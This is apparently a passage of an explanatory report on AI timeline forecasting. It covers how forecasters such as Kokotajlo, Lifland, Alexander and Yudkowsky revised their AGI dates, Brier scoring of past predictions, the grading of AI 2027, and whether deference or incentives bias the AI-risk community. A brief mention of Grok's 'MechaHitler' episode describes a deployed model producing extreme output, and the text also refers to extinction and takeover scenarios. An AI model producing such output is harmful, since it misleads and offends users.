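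Alexander says he has not changed his mind since *AI 2027*, and his dated statements are mostly consistent with this. In 2025 he gave about a 20% chance that things would go as fast as the scenario, and said his median was in the later 2020s or early 2030s. In June 2026 he gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2027, with a median of 2034, defining AGI as an AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. That median is at the late end of his earlier range, or slightly beyond it. In the scenario he considers most likely, however, AGI arrives in 2031.

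### The revised dates in the newspapers

In January 2026 several newspapers reported that forecasters of AI catastrophe had backed down. The *Irish Examiner*, in "AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity", reported that Kokotajlo's group now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s "as opposed to 2027", and gave 2034 as the date for superintelligence. *The Guardian*, *The Independent* and the *Daily Mirror* ran similar stories.

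The comparison mixed two kinds of forecast. When *AI 2027* came out, 2027 was the mode, the single most likely year. The new dates were either medians or the model's output when every input was set to its median. A newspaper that compares a forecaster's mode from one year with her median from the next can report a delay of several years even if she hasn't changed her mind.

Kokotajlo and Lifland had changed their minds, though. Kokotajlo's median date for AGI was about two and a half years later than it had been in April 2025, and Lifland's was about three and a half years later. The model's date for full automation of coding had moved later by three to five years. The newspapers were right that the forecasts had moved later and roughly right about how far, but they were wrong to suggest that the group had once been confident of 2027. Several also presented the forecast on the project's website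 as Kokotajlo's when it used Lifland's inputs, which give later dates.

The project was partly to blame, because it had put 2027 in its title and, as it admitted, had not prominently displayed its old medians or its new mode. On 22 November 2025, before the articles appeared, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) had added a note to *AI 2027* saying that 2027 was their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. *The Guardian*'s article, in Antena 3's version, called 2027 a "most likely" guess and mentioned that other members of the team expected later dates, but still compared that guess with the new median. After the articles came out, the project changed its website to show Kokotajlo's inputs by default and wrote to the newspapers, only one of which replied, denying any mistake.

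### Are the forecasts narrower?

Forecasters can become more confident without changing their median, so the width of their range matters too. Lifland's range remains very wide. In December 2025 he gave a 10% chance of an automated coder by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. His April 2025 range for the similar superhuman coder ran from 2026 to after 2050. In June 2026 Alexander gave a 25% chance that AGI comes after 2045, partly to allow for the possibility that he is "fundamentally wrong about everything".

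Kokotajlo's latest forecast does look narrower. In April 2026 he apparently gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and a 50% chance by July 2029, a difference of 25 percentage points over about 18 months. In August he gave it 23% by the end of 2027 and 50% by November 2028, a difference of 27 points over less than 11 months. Readers argued about the drop from 25% to 23%, which may be trivial, but together with the earlier median it roughly doubled the probability he gave to a typical month of 2028.

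He had said he was slightly more confident because several methods now gave him similar dates. Some of the narrowing may also come from the August forecast's assumption that no government slows AI down, which removes one way AGI could arrive late.

The two men's AGI medians also haven't converged. They were three years apart in April 2025 and about four years apart a year later. The gap should have closed if working together had simply led everyone to give the same number. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog found it odd that the two still published separate forecasts, and asked whether they were failing to persuade each other.

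### Plainer words

Yudkowsky's language has become more categorical about disaster. The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is conditional but doesn't include "probably". He wrote just as flatly in 1996, when he was urging people to hurry towards the singularity, so his tone was certain before he became pessimistic. The book was also part of MIRI's effort to warn the public, and a properly qualified title would have sold fewer copies. Readers still need to consult more careful statements elsewhere to find out how sure he and Soares are.

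The *AI 2027* forecasters have become less confident. In a note added to the forecast, they say they don't know exactly when AGI will be built, and they now warn on their methods page that their approach relies on intuition. Bouchard, by contrast, began the post about shrinking numbers by declaring that AGI would neither exist nor be imminent on 1 January 2030.

A detailed story can make its writers seem more certain than they are. Lifland says on AXRP that the team wanted *AI 2027* to be as plausible as that level of detail allowed, and knew that many of the particulars were unlikely. He thinks they gave perhaps a 10–20% chance to the specific goal they assigned to the AI. They wrote a second, happier ending partly because they feared that a single ending would overstate their confidence. They considered the ending in which humanity dies more likely.

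Readers can easily miss that each added detail makes a story less likely to be entirely right, because it also makes the story feel more real. If a story has ten independent details and each is 80% likely, the chance that all ten are right is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises AI forecasts, called the scenario a work of fiction. It is fiction, and its authors chose that form because they thought more people would read it and take it seriously.

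### When should someone expect to change her mind?

Becoming more confident is only a fault if the evidence doesn't justify it. In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), Carlsmith argues that if people can predict how worried they will feel once they see very advanced AI up close, they should worry accordingly now.

This follows from the rule in the Sequences that possible rises and falls in an estimate must cancel out, so a person's present estimate has to equal the weighted average of her possible later ones. Suppose she puts P(doom) at 10% but is 80% sure that, when she meets a really capable AI in 2030, she will raise it to 40%. Her expected future estimate is then at least

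0.8 × 40% = 32%

so she can't consistently say 10% today. If she thinks there is only a 20% chance that she will rise to 40%, this contributes 8 points to the average. The other 80% of cases must supply the remaining 2 points, so in those cases her estimate must fall to 2.5% on average. A person with a low P(doom) should therefore expect to become slightly less worried most of the time, with a small chance of becoming much more so.

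The rule also limits how often large changes should happen. Someone who gives an event probability *p* should see at most a *p*/*q* chance of ever raising it to a higher probability *q*. Lifland's record allows a rough test. In 2021 he gave a little over 10% to transformative AI by 2036, and in July 2022 about 20%. By April 2025 his median for AGI was 2031, so he gave AGI by 2036 more than 50%. A consistent person starting at 10% should have given that rise at most a 20% chance. Transformative AI and AGI are not defined in quite the same way, but his move towards earlier dates is compatible with good reasoning and moderately surprising news. It doesn't prove that he reasoned well, since someone who was too sceptical in 2021 would have left the same record.

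The rule applies to the probability of a fixed event, such as AGI by 2036, but median dates can drift in a predictable direction. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance in each year that it hasn't yet arrived. Her median is always about 6.6 years away, because 0.9^6.6 is roughly one half. Each year without AGI moves her median date back by a year, as she expected, so a postponed date doesn't always reflect a mistake. This effect can't explain all of the 2025 delay, though, because Kokotajlo's median moved back by about two and a half years in nine months.

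Swings can be as suspicious as a steady drift. For a consistent person, the squared changes in a probability *p* should on average add up to the fall in *p*(1 − *p*), which measures her remaining uncertainty. Someone who goes from 50% to 20% and back to 50% has two squared changes of 0.09, a total of 0.18, yet her uncertainty hasn't fallen. She might just have received misleading news, but a person who does this repeatedly is overreacting.

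Kokotajlo put the chance of AGI by the end of 2030 at well above 50% in April 2025, almost exactly 50% in January 2026, and well above 50% again by August. The general mood swung too. Wiblin published an explanation of why timelines were getting longer just as they began to shorten, and called it perhaps the worst-timed thing he had ever published. He notes that opinion about AI has risen and fallen since 2021 "somewhat independently of the underlying technical reality". The Epoch Capabilities Index rose at a fairly steady rate through both the gloom of late 2025 and the excitement that followed.

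Much of Kokotajlo's move towards later dates came from correcting a faulty model, so it is better evidence of the quality of the April 2025 forecast than of how he reacts to news. Even a consistent forecaster can discover mistakes, so she should keep her range wide to allow for those she hasn't found. Lifland now lengthens his timelines to allow for such mistakes.

More data should usually make a forecaster more certain. A reader asked the AI Futures Project whether another year of evidence should reduce its uncertainty about when an automated coder will arrive. The project replied that on average it should, "or else we're messing something up", but that the range could easily widen if AGI turned out to be further away, because the probability would then spread over more years. Kokotajlo's narrower range in August 2026 is therefore a problem only to the extent that the methods he found in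 agreement were not independent.

The reasons people give for changing their forecasts are often more informative than the forecasts themselves. Lifland attributes his 2022 change to having badly underestimated AI's progress on tests of mathematics and general knowledge, which is a good reason. In 2021 he had been discounting short timelines because he thought the people drawn to AI safety were biased towards them, so his initial estimate may have been too late. He has forgotten exactly why he moved his estimate from 2038 to 2035 in mid-2024, but thinks it was partly from "spending a bunch of time around people with shorter timelines". Those people may have known things he didn't. If they had also taken their dates from one another, he was counting the same evidence several times.

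## Whose predictions have come true?

Nobody can yet score a forecast of AGI in 2030, but Rationalists and sceptics have both made other predictions that we can now check. To compare them fairly, we need to know what each person predicted, when, with what probability, and what happened. Yudkowsky's earliest forecasts were bad, and *AI 2027* predicted somewhat faster progress in 2025 than there was. But some of the largest errors came from forecasters who expected little of AI.

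### How to score a probability

The usual measure is the *Brier score*. For a yes-or-no question it is

(p − o)²

where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. Perfect foresight scores 0, a guess of 50% always scores 0.25, and complete confidence in the wrong answer scores 1.

Suppose two people forecast ten unlikely events, and one of the ten happens. The first person gave each event a 10% chance. Her squared error is 0.01 on each of the nine events that didn't happen and 0.81 on the one that did, an average of 0.09. The second person gave each event a 0% chance, so his squared error is 0 on nine events and 1 on the tenth, an average of 0.10. Her lower average means she did better by this measure, even though nine of the ten events she warned about didn't happen.

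If someone gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving by a certain year and it doesn't arrive, the forecast may still have been a good one. A single question isn't enough to tell which of two forecasters is better calibrated. A prediction without a number can't be given a Brier score.

### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad sets six very hard problems each year for the world's best school-age mathematicians. In November 2021 Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed whether an AI would win a gold medal there by 2025. According to Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano gave a probability of 8% and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%.

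The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting tournaments, put a similar question to 169 superforecasters and subject experts in 2022. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance to the outcome that occurred, and experts gave it 8.6%.

In July 2025, AI systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. According to the programmer Simon Willison, each scored 35 points out of 42. Luong and Lockhart (2025) announced Google's result in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*. The table gives the Brier scores.

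| Forecaster | Probability of gold | Score, given that AI won gold | Score if AI had failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2021 | 16% | 0.71 | 0.026 |
| Experts, 2022 | 8.6% | 0.84 | 0.007 |
| Christiano, 2021 | 8% | 0.85 | 0.006 |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 2.3% | 0.95 | 0.001 |

Yudkowsky did best of the four, but on this question all of them did much worse than someone who had said 50%. His win over Christiano is only modest evidence that he is the better forecaster. He had thought the event twice as likely as Christiano did, so by Bayes' theorem an observer who had trusted them equally should now give Yudkowsky twice as much weight. If AI had failed, the observer should have favoured Christiano by a factor of only 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1. Christiano proposed this rule but later stopped recommending it, because neither of them had thought very carefully about the question.

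Christiano had also given a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in the contest, which is usually the sixth. In 2025 both systems solved the first five problems but not the sixth, so that forecast looks good.

He wrote in advance that if he lost, he might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a very sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%. Writing this down beforehand made it harder for him to dismiss the result afterwards.

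Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding anything else to bet on. Christiano had hoped that Yudkowsky would call some event very unlikely, but they found no clean disagreement that "would resolve before the end of days". Yudkowsky replied that he had named several events that were more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as the world economy doubling within four years before the world ends. Christiano was willing to bet on fast growth, but Yudkowsky could hardly win that bet until shortly before the end of the world, when the money would be of little use to him.

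Some people close to the community also doubted that AI would get this far. *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* describes a wager with Michael Vassar, a former president of the Singularity Institute, who bet against it. He appears to have lost, based on the July 2025 results.

### Superforecasters and experts on AI tests

Forecasters underestimated AI progress on four of the tournament's questions, including the one about the Olympiad. The other three were about benchmarks. Experts gave a 21% chance to the result that AI achieved on MATH, a set of competition math problems, and superforecasters gave it 9%. The figures were 25% and 7% for MMLU, which has exam questions from many subjects, and 44% and 20% for QuALITY, which tests understanding of long texts. Across all four questions, the Forecasting Research Institute puts the average at 24.6% for experts and 9.7% for superforecasters.

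The superforecasters' low figures are among the clearest evidence of how a sceptical outlook has performed, although superforecasters aren't taking part in the dispute the way Thorstad and Narayanan are. On AI, that outlook has performed badly. The four errors aren't separate failures, because anyone who underestimated large language models would probably have made all of them.

The forecasters weren't cautious about every technology. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions with known answers, on subjects from AI to bioweapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters were no more accurate than rules that assumed either no change or a continuation of the current trend. These rules did well partly because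 many of the questions concerned slow changes or unlikely events that didn't happen.

Experts were still underestimating AI at the end of 2025. Between 20 November and 20 December, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel what share of the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, the best AI would solve. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*.

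This looks like five years' progress in a few weeks, but a reader pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five of them, while four earlier models had each solved one, covering three different problems in total. Each problem is worth almost seven percentage points, so a little luck could change the score a lot. Even so, the forecast for 2026 amounted to about two problems, and it had already proved too low before the year began.

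### Yudkowsky's early forecasts

Yudkowsky's best-known failed predictions are much older than the Olympiad bet. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, collected several of them in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* (2022), which he mostly wrote after the "death with dignity" post. He wanted to show that people should not adopt Yudkowsky's probability of doom just because Yudkowsky holds it.

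In 1999 Yudkowsky guessed that transformative nanotechnology, which would let people build things atom by atom, would arrive "no later than 2010". He was virtually certain that someone would misuse it, and thought humanity would destroy itself unless superintelligence came first. Garfinkel understands this concern to be a substantial part of why the institute that became MIRI was founded. In 2001 Yudkowsky apparently believed that his small team could build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". The institute also worked on a programming language called Flare, and promised in the documentation that it would solve problems no other language could realistically handle.

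The AI and nanotechnology predictions failed, and Garfinkel thinks little useful came of the technical work. Yudkowsky was only about twenty when he made the nanotechnology forecast, but Garfinkel still considers it informative because Yudkowsky, then as now, gave an unusually high probability to imminent doom from a new technology.

Garfinkel also complains that Yudkowsky has never publicly taken these misses into account. That is a little too strong, because the year before, Yudkowsky had included his failed 1999 forecast of superhuman AI in his dialogue about Bio Anchors. But he used it to attack a method of forecasting, and it did not make him less sure of doom.

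Sceptics from the same period also have a mixed record. Garfinkel finds that Hanson's side of the 2008 debate has held up better than Yudkowsky's picture of "a brain in a box in a basement", because AI has needed enormous amounts of computing power and data. But Hanson praised Cyc, a project to give a computer common sense by entering facts by hand, which now looks like a dead end.

Garfinkel says that he picked bad predictions and that a full review would make Yudkowsky look better. He thought there was about a 50% chance that he would have to correct something. He considers the selection fair because Yudkowsky already has a lot of influence and often draws attention to his own successes. However, a list of only failures or only successes can't show how often Yudkowsky is right. To find that out, someone would have to collect all of his predictions, including the dull ones.

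Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected that people who say nothing bold have no failures to list. He wrote that "a mixed track record is the price of entry" for anyone who breaks new ground. He agrees that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, but would still trust the general direction of Yudkowsky's views more than almost anyone else's. Ngo's main evidence is that the effective altruism community has moved strongly towards those views over a decade. This shows that Yudkowsky was persuasive and early, but it isn't independent evidence that he was right.

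Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, replied that the exact probabilities matter when people decide what to do. If AI is 99.99% certain to kill everyone, preventing a plague that could end humanity makes a difference in only one case in 10,000, but if the chance is below 50%, it does so in more than half of cases. Ngo gives a good reason to read Yudkowsky's arguments, but not to adopt his probabilities. Garfinkel later said that in a second version he would either drop his overall claim about how far people should defer to Yudkowsky or defend it more explicitly.

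### Kokotajlo's two scenarios

Kokotajlo's record is shorter and better. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story about AI. He correctly expected chatbots to become popular and training to become far more expensive. Some advances came sooner than he predicted. In the story, AI matches expert players of the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but Meta's Cicero came close in 2022. He has also acknowledged that AI propaganda has been less effective than he feared. Much of the story came true, but it doesn't give probabilities for its events, so we can't tell how well calibrated he was.

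*AI 2027* contains more predictions that can be measured. In February 2026 its authors graded those for 2025 in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). For each one they estimated a *pace of progress*, where 1 means that progress is as fast as in the scenario and 0.5 means that it is half as fast. The table shows some of the predictions they discuss.

| Measure | *AI 2027* | Reality |
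|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, in mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue in late 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over its US rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The authors concluded that AI was progressing at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They got this figure by grouping the predictions into categories and then combining the categories. The simple average of the individual predictions was 75%, and the median was 84%. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which was mostly growing on schedule, so they raised the simple average.

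A made-up example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the seven computing predictions all have a pace of 1 and the other eight, in four more categories, have a pace of 0.5. The average prediction is

(7 × 1 + 8 × 0.5) / 15 = 0.73

but the average category is

(1 + 4 × 0.5) / 5 = 0.60

The authors prefer categories because they are less uncertain about how much computing power companies will have than about what AI will be able to do with it. This is reasonable, but another defensible method would have given them 84% instead of 65%, and a reader who sees only the 65% wouldn't know that.

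The *AI 2027* team also faced an awkward choice of baseline when grading its own predictions. METR's time horizons were growing 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the team's model in which a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the mistaken curve published alongside the scenario. The team reported both figures, but someone who wanted to praise or attack *AI 2027* could quote just one.

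The prediction about how much AI speeds up research was even harder to grade, because the authors had to estimate both its starting point and the result. They lowered their estimate for early 2025 after a METR experiment in which AI slowed programmers down. Their estimate for the end of the year was then about the same as their original estimate for the start, which their method counts as very slow progress. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project said the grade was arguably too harsh, since AI's help had increased a good deal during the year.

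The authors marked most of their scenario's descriptions as accurate. AI agents were impressive but unreliable, for instance, and although advertisers presented them as personal assistants, few people ended up using them. Some of these predictions were easy. The authors admit that a long passage on how companies train AI was already true when they published it. They also predicted that AIs in ordinary use would no longer cause incidents as extreme as those of 2023–2024 unless a user encouraged them, but they left it unclear whether Grok's "MechaHitler" episode counts as a miss. A reader asked how they could grade a company's lead without saying which company was ahead. Independent graders using rules fixed in advance would have avoided most of these problems.

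In August 2026 the AI Futures Project revised the figure to 70–90%, but it had also changed the list of predictions, so the revision doesn't necessarily mean progress sped up. It removed the predictions about benchmarks in mid-2025 and computing power in late 2025, dropped one about a Chinese company for lack of data, and split the estimate of research speed-ups into two. Its biggest error was about public worry over AI, which did not increase in the survey it had chosen. It also found no sign that China had merged its AI projects, which happens in the scenario in mid-2026. Its guess that Chinese models would be about six months behind was close to the measured gap of seven months.

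An automated coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's pace, and in early 2028 at 60%. Kokotajlo moved his own forecast only one month earlier because of this calculation, and he was right not to rely on it heavily. In the scenario, progress is fast but fairly ordinary in 2025 and 2026, and the takeoff comes in 2027. Someone who thought AI would remain a normal technology could have predicted much the same for 2025, so the grades so far hardly test the disputed part of *AI 2027*.

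### A survey of forecasts for 2025

A better way to compare people with different timelines is to ask them all the same questions. The website AI Digest did this for 2025, with 421 participants, and analysed the results with Epoch AI and the AI Futures Project. Half the participants expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. On average, then, their outlook was close to that of the more worried Rationalists.

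| What they forecast for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
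| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

The median forecasts were good for RE-Bench and FrontierMath but much too low for revenue. In this survey, people who expect AGI soon underestimated how much customers would pay, although they are often accused of taking test scores too seriously and forgetting how slowly businesses change. Part of the error came from an outdated starting figure in the survey, but Epoch AI calculates that even with the correct figure, a typical optimistic forecast would have been about $19 billion.

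Participants could also give 80% ranges. About 87% of these contained the true answer for RE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, so they were slightly too wide, but only 58% did for revenue, so those were much too narrow. This is a limited check of calibration because everyone answered the same few questions, and one surprising result could make most of them wrong at once.

They did less well on OpenAI's own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median participant gave a 60% chance that the company would raise its cybersecurity rating, 65% for its rating of AI's ability to act on its own, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers. All three ratings went up. The average Brier score is

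(0.16 + 0.1225 + 0.49) / 3 ≈ 0.26

or slightly worse than answering 50% each time. Three questions are too few to show a lack of skill. The main error was expecting too little help from AI with biological weapons, which is the opposite of what one would expect from a group that exaggerates AI's dangers.

Participants who expected human-level machines after 2030 predicted scores on the five tests slightly better than those who expected such machines sooner, but the difference could easily be due to chance. People can agree about next year's scores and still disagree about AGI. Lifland and Ege Erdil of Mechanize, for example, disagree mainly over how much a high score indicates about an AI's ability to do real work.

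Cotra came third, although her Bio Anchors forecast had badly underestimated how fast algorithms would improve. She wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that she had been somewhat too optimistic about test scores and much too pessimistic about revenue. Forecasts for 2026 may be underestimating progress, which is the more familiar error. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviews a set of predictions made in January, and by early March the one for METR's 50% time horizon already looked clearly too low.

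### Are good forecasters right about extinction?

The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament was partly meant to find out whether people who forecast the near future well agree about the distant future. The correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of long-run risk were all close to zero. If the most accurate forecasters had also been the most worried about extinction, that would have been a reason to worry more.

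Forecasting skill may still be relevant to predicting extinction. Most of the 38 questions weren't about AI, and accuracy on the price of hydrogen may be a poor measure of how well someone understands neural networks. Even a perfect record of predicting AI test results would mainly support the first premise of the argument for extinction, that AI will come to exceed human ability, and wouldn't show what goals a superintelligence would have. The superforecasters' errors are therefore a good reason to distrust their long timelines, but a much weaker reason to distrust their low estimates of P(doom).

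The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he has said so, the superforecasters will score 0.98 and the experts 0.83, both very poor. Otherwise they will score 0.0001 and 0.008, and hardly anyone will notice that the experts had thought such a statement nine times as likely as the superforecasters had.

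## Does the community's make-up bias its conclusions?

Nobody's forecasting record can settle whether a superintelligence would be deadly, so many people rely on those who have thought about it longest. Many of those they rely on know each other, have read the same essays and work for the same few organisations. Critics suspect that this has made them overconfident. They argue that the community attracts people who are already worried, that members copy each other's estimates, that some of them benefit from alarm, and that the community behaves like a religion waiting for the end of the world. Some of these causal claims may be true and others false.

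### Who joins, and which arguments they hear

People who find the case for AI doom silly usually work on something else, while those who find it convincing may spend a career on it. After some years, most of the people who know the subject well are those the argument persuaded. A newcomer who asks them will get a lopsided answer even if they are all honest. Members of the forecasting group Samotsvety have compared this with Christian theology, where far more people work full time on defending the faith than on refuting it. They also pointed out that defenders of evolution once built up similar stocks of answers to creationists. So the imbalance doesn't mean the defenders are wrong, but it does mean that winning most of the debates is weak evidence that they are right.

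*Existential risk from AI survey results* describes a survey of 44 people in which respondents from MIRI gave much higher estimates of the risk than the others, as one reader had predicted. MIRI may hire people who are already very worried, working there may make them worried, or its staff may know more about the risk. Only the last explanation would give outsiders a reason to raise their own estimates, and the survey can't distinguish between the three. Asking recruits for their estimates before they start and again a year later would help.

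Arguments go through a filter too. Doubters tend to have different objections, and some people who campaign about AI risk say they can win almost anyone over, but only one at a time. Suppose 20 doubters each raise a different objection that would be fatal if it were sound, and the campaigner answers each so well that it has only a 10% chance of being sound. Each doubter reasonably gives way. But if the objections are independent, the chance that at least one of them is sound is

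1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

or 88%. Nobody notices, because the 20 never meet. Real objections overlap and few of them are fatal, so the true figure would be lower, but a long run of won arguments can still hide a lost one.

There are more counterarguments than this suggests. Academics win recognition for showing what language models can't do, even though no organisation gathers their papers into a case against AI risk. Thorstad, Narayanan and Kapoor have also written long critiques recently. Selection can also bias conclusions in the other direction. The people who run foundations are often generalists who trust economic arguments, and they may give too little weight to what specialists see in the technology.

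Joining the community may also change people's views. Those who move to the San Francisco Bay Area often come to think the risk is higher. They might be learning from colleagues who see new systems first, or adopting the opinion that earns respect there. A co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, which ran workshops on reasoning, said after leaving that the workshops had a mostly hidden aim of making people afraid of AI and perhaps recruiting them for projects like MIRI's. The co-founder also said the centre became more honest in 2016, when it openly made existential risk its purpose. If this one former insider's account is accurate, some members became worried in a setting designed to worry them, which is a reason to give their agreement less weight.

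### Ten voices or one?

Agreement about timelines is strong evidence only if people reached their views independently. In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* (2022), Sam Clarke suspected that people were treating each other's timelines as independent when everything they knew came from "the same (e.g.) ten people".

This can make a large difference. Suppose a claim starts with a probability of 1%, or odds of 1 to 99. Ten observers then each report evidence that is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. If their reports rest on *k* independent sources, the odds become 3^k to 99.

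| Where the ten reports come from | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| ten independent sources | 59,049 to 99 | 99.8% |
| three independent sources | 27 to 99 | 21% |
| one source, whom the other nine repeat | 3 to 99 | 2.9% |

A listener hears the same ten reports in every row. To judge how strong they are as evidence, she has to ask where each person got the information.

In October 2022, 91 users of LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum answered Clarke's survey about whose AGI timelines they relied on most. They most often named themselves and Cotra, each at least twice as often as anyone else. Kokotajlo, Christiano, Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy came next. Clarke and a colleague grouped Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky together because their views depended on similar assumptions, so there were fewer independent sources than names. The respondents were volunteers,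 and some may have claimed to rely on their own view because it sounds better. One reader of the results admitted that even a view that felt independent had been heavily influenced by hearing Cotra's and Kokotajlo's dates.

Anyone who borrowed Cotra's Bio Anchors date also borrowed her underestimate of algorithmic progress, which made AGI look further away. Copying spreads whatever errors the source contains, so it can explain why estimates cluster, but not why they would be too early or too alarming. To explain that, critics need to show that the people being copied were themselves biased towards alarm.

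A belief adopted from someone else is also hard to revise. *Dangers of deference* (2022), by the LessWrong writer TsviBT, points out that someone who accepts a conclusion without the reasons for it can't tell which new evidence should change it. In *The problem of graceful deference* (2025), TsviBT writes that when people asked him in 2016 why he was working on decision theory, he gave a technical justification. He now wishes he had said that it was mainly because Yudkowsky worked on it. He thinks this kind of deference led the community to put too much effort into technical research and too little into persuading people not to build AGI. He also thinks the apparent consensus that AGI is less than a decade away is somewhat overconfident, and less of a consensus than it looks.

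Shared timelines affect which research gets funded. One LessWrong user recalls asking more than five funders about research on enhancing human intelligence. All of them said AGI would arrive too soon for it to matter. If they had all taken their timelines from the same few people, one person's error could have cut off funding for the whole field.

People can also shift toward the opposite of someone else's view, which a reader of Clarke's post called "anti-deference". If Gary Marcus says that deep learning can't lead to AGI, people who don't take him seriously may become more confident that it will, even though they have learned nothing about deep learning.

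Some forecasters try to keep readers from counting the same opinions twice. *Broad Timelines* is by one who usually states probabilities close to what they would be without allowing for other people's opinions. Allowing for them would make this forecaster's range slightly wider and the median later. The published numbers are therefore a little bolder than the forecaster's full view, and readers could easily mistake this for overconfidence.

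### Who gains from an early date?

An AI company that persuades investors AGI is near can raise more money. In 2019 LessWrong users argued fiercely over whether incentives like this had misled people, including Rationalists, into expecting AGI too soon. Nonprofits and universities had a motive too, since advice about a technology is easier to sell when the technology has great promise and great dangers. Some people who expected AGI soon made the problem worse by refusing to explain why, for fear of helping somebody build it, so outsiders couldn't check their reasoning. One participant suggested that they publish their probabilities anyway and say how much depended on reasons they couldn't share.

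Alexander replied that he could imagine an equally persuasive essay about bias towards late AGI dates, or towards either American political party. He suggested asking AI researchers which opinions they would feel uncomfortable expressing. The critics answered that a court doesn't refuse to hear one party because the other could also make a case. That is fair, but a court hears both parties before it decides, and we can learn little from a list of one side's motives until we compare it with the other side's.

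People who thought AGI was far away could also be biased. At the time, Hinton, LeCun and Bengio had all publicly said it was, and this was the respectable view. Researchers who had lived through earlier collapses in AI funding feared that exaggerated promises would cause another, so they had a financial reason to sound cautious.

Six years later, one participant who had shared the critics' suspicions wrote that AI's promoters had been broadly right in 2019, whatever their incentives, because people were drastically underrating AI. The participant was referring to AI's practical importance, not the date of AGI, which is still an open question. Still, anyone who had dismissed the promoters because of their motives would have been wrong about how important AI was.

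Sceptics have interests of their own. The critics who founded Mechanize, for example, run a company that aims to automate work. A researcher who has argued for years that present methods are a dead end would be embarrassed if those methods led to AGI. Sceptics who write at length about AI risk are also an unusual sample of sceptics, since most people who find the subject silly never write about it.

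### The comparison with religion

A *millenarian* movement expects the world to be transformed soon, through catastrophe, salvation or both. Rationalists who expect AI to bring either extinction or an age of plenty can sound similar. *Doomer-Described Artificial SuperIntelligence is an Anti-Science Pseudo-Religion* complains that believers move the date whenever they turn out to be wrong. In *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble popping* (2025), Bouchard suggests that 0.00% of millenarian beliefs have proved correct.

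Past failures are a good reason to start with a low probability. But a prediction of human extinction could never appear in the record as a success, because nobody would survive to record it. Predictions of paradise or lesser upheavals could, so their failures are better evidence for Bouchard's argument. The answer also depends on which predictions belong in the comparison. Physicists who warned in 1939 that an atomic bomb was possible correctly predicted a weapon of unprecedented power.

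We also can't learn much from the resemblance itself. People who sincerely thought the world was in danger would meet often, give money and try to recruit others, whether or not the danger was real. Behaviour that is much more likely if they are wrong, such as refusing to let evidence change their minds, would count against them.

Bouchard describes two ways of refusing to admit that a forecast failed. Bouchard says the futurist Ray Kurzweil reinterprets his failed predictions until they look correct. Elon Musk has said every year for about seven years that Tesla's cars will drive themselves within about a year. Bouchard accepts that postponing a forecast isn't wrong in itself and knows of no clear rule for when it becomes an excuse. Unlike either man, Kokotajlo has moved his dates both earlier and later and published his reasons.

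The same test applies to sceptics. Bouchard wrote in late 2025 that generative AI could do little of practical or financial value for businesses. At the time, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had combined revenue of about $30 billion a year. Customers evidently found the products worth paying for, though revenue isn't profit and AI investment could still crash.

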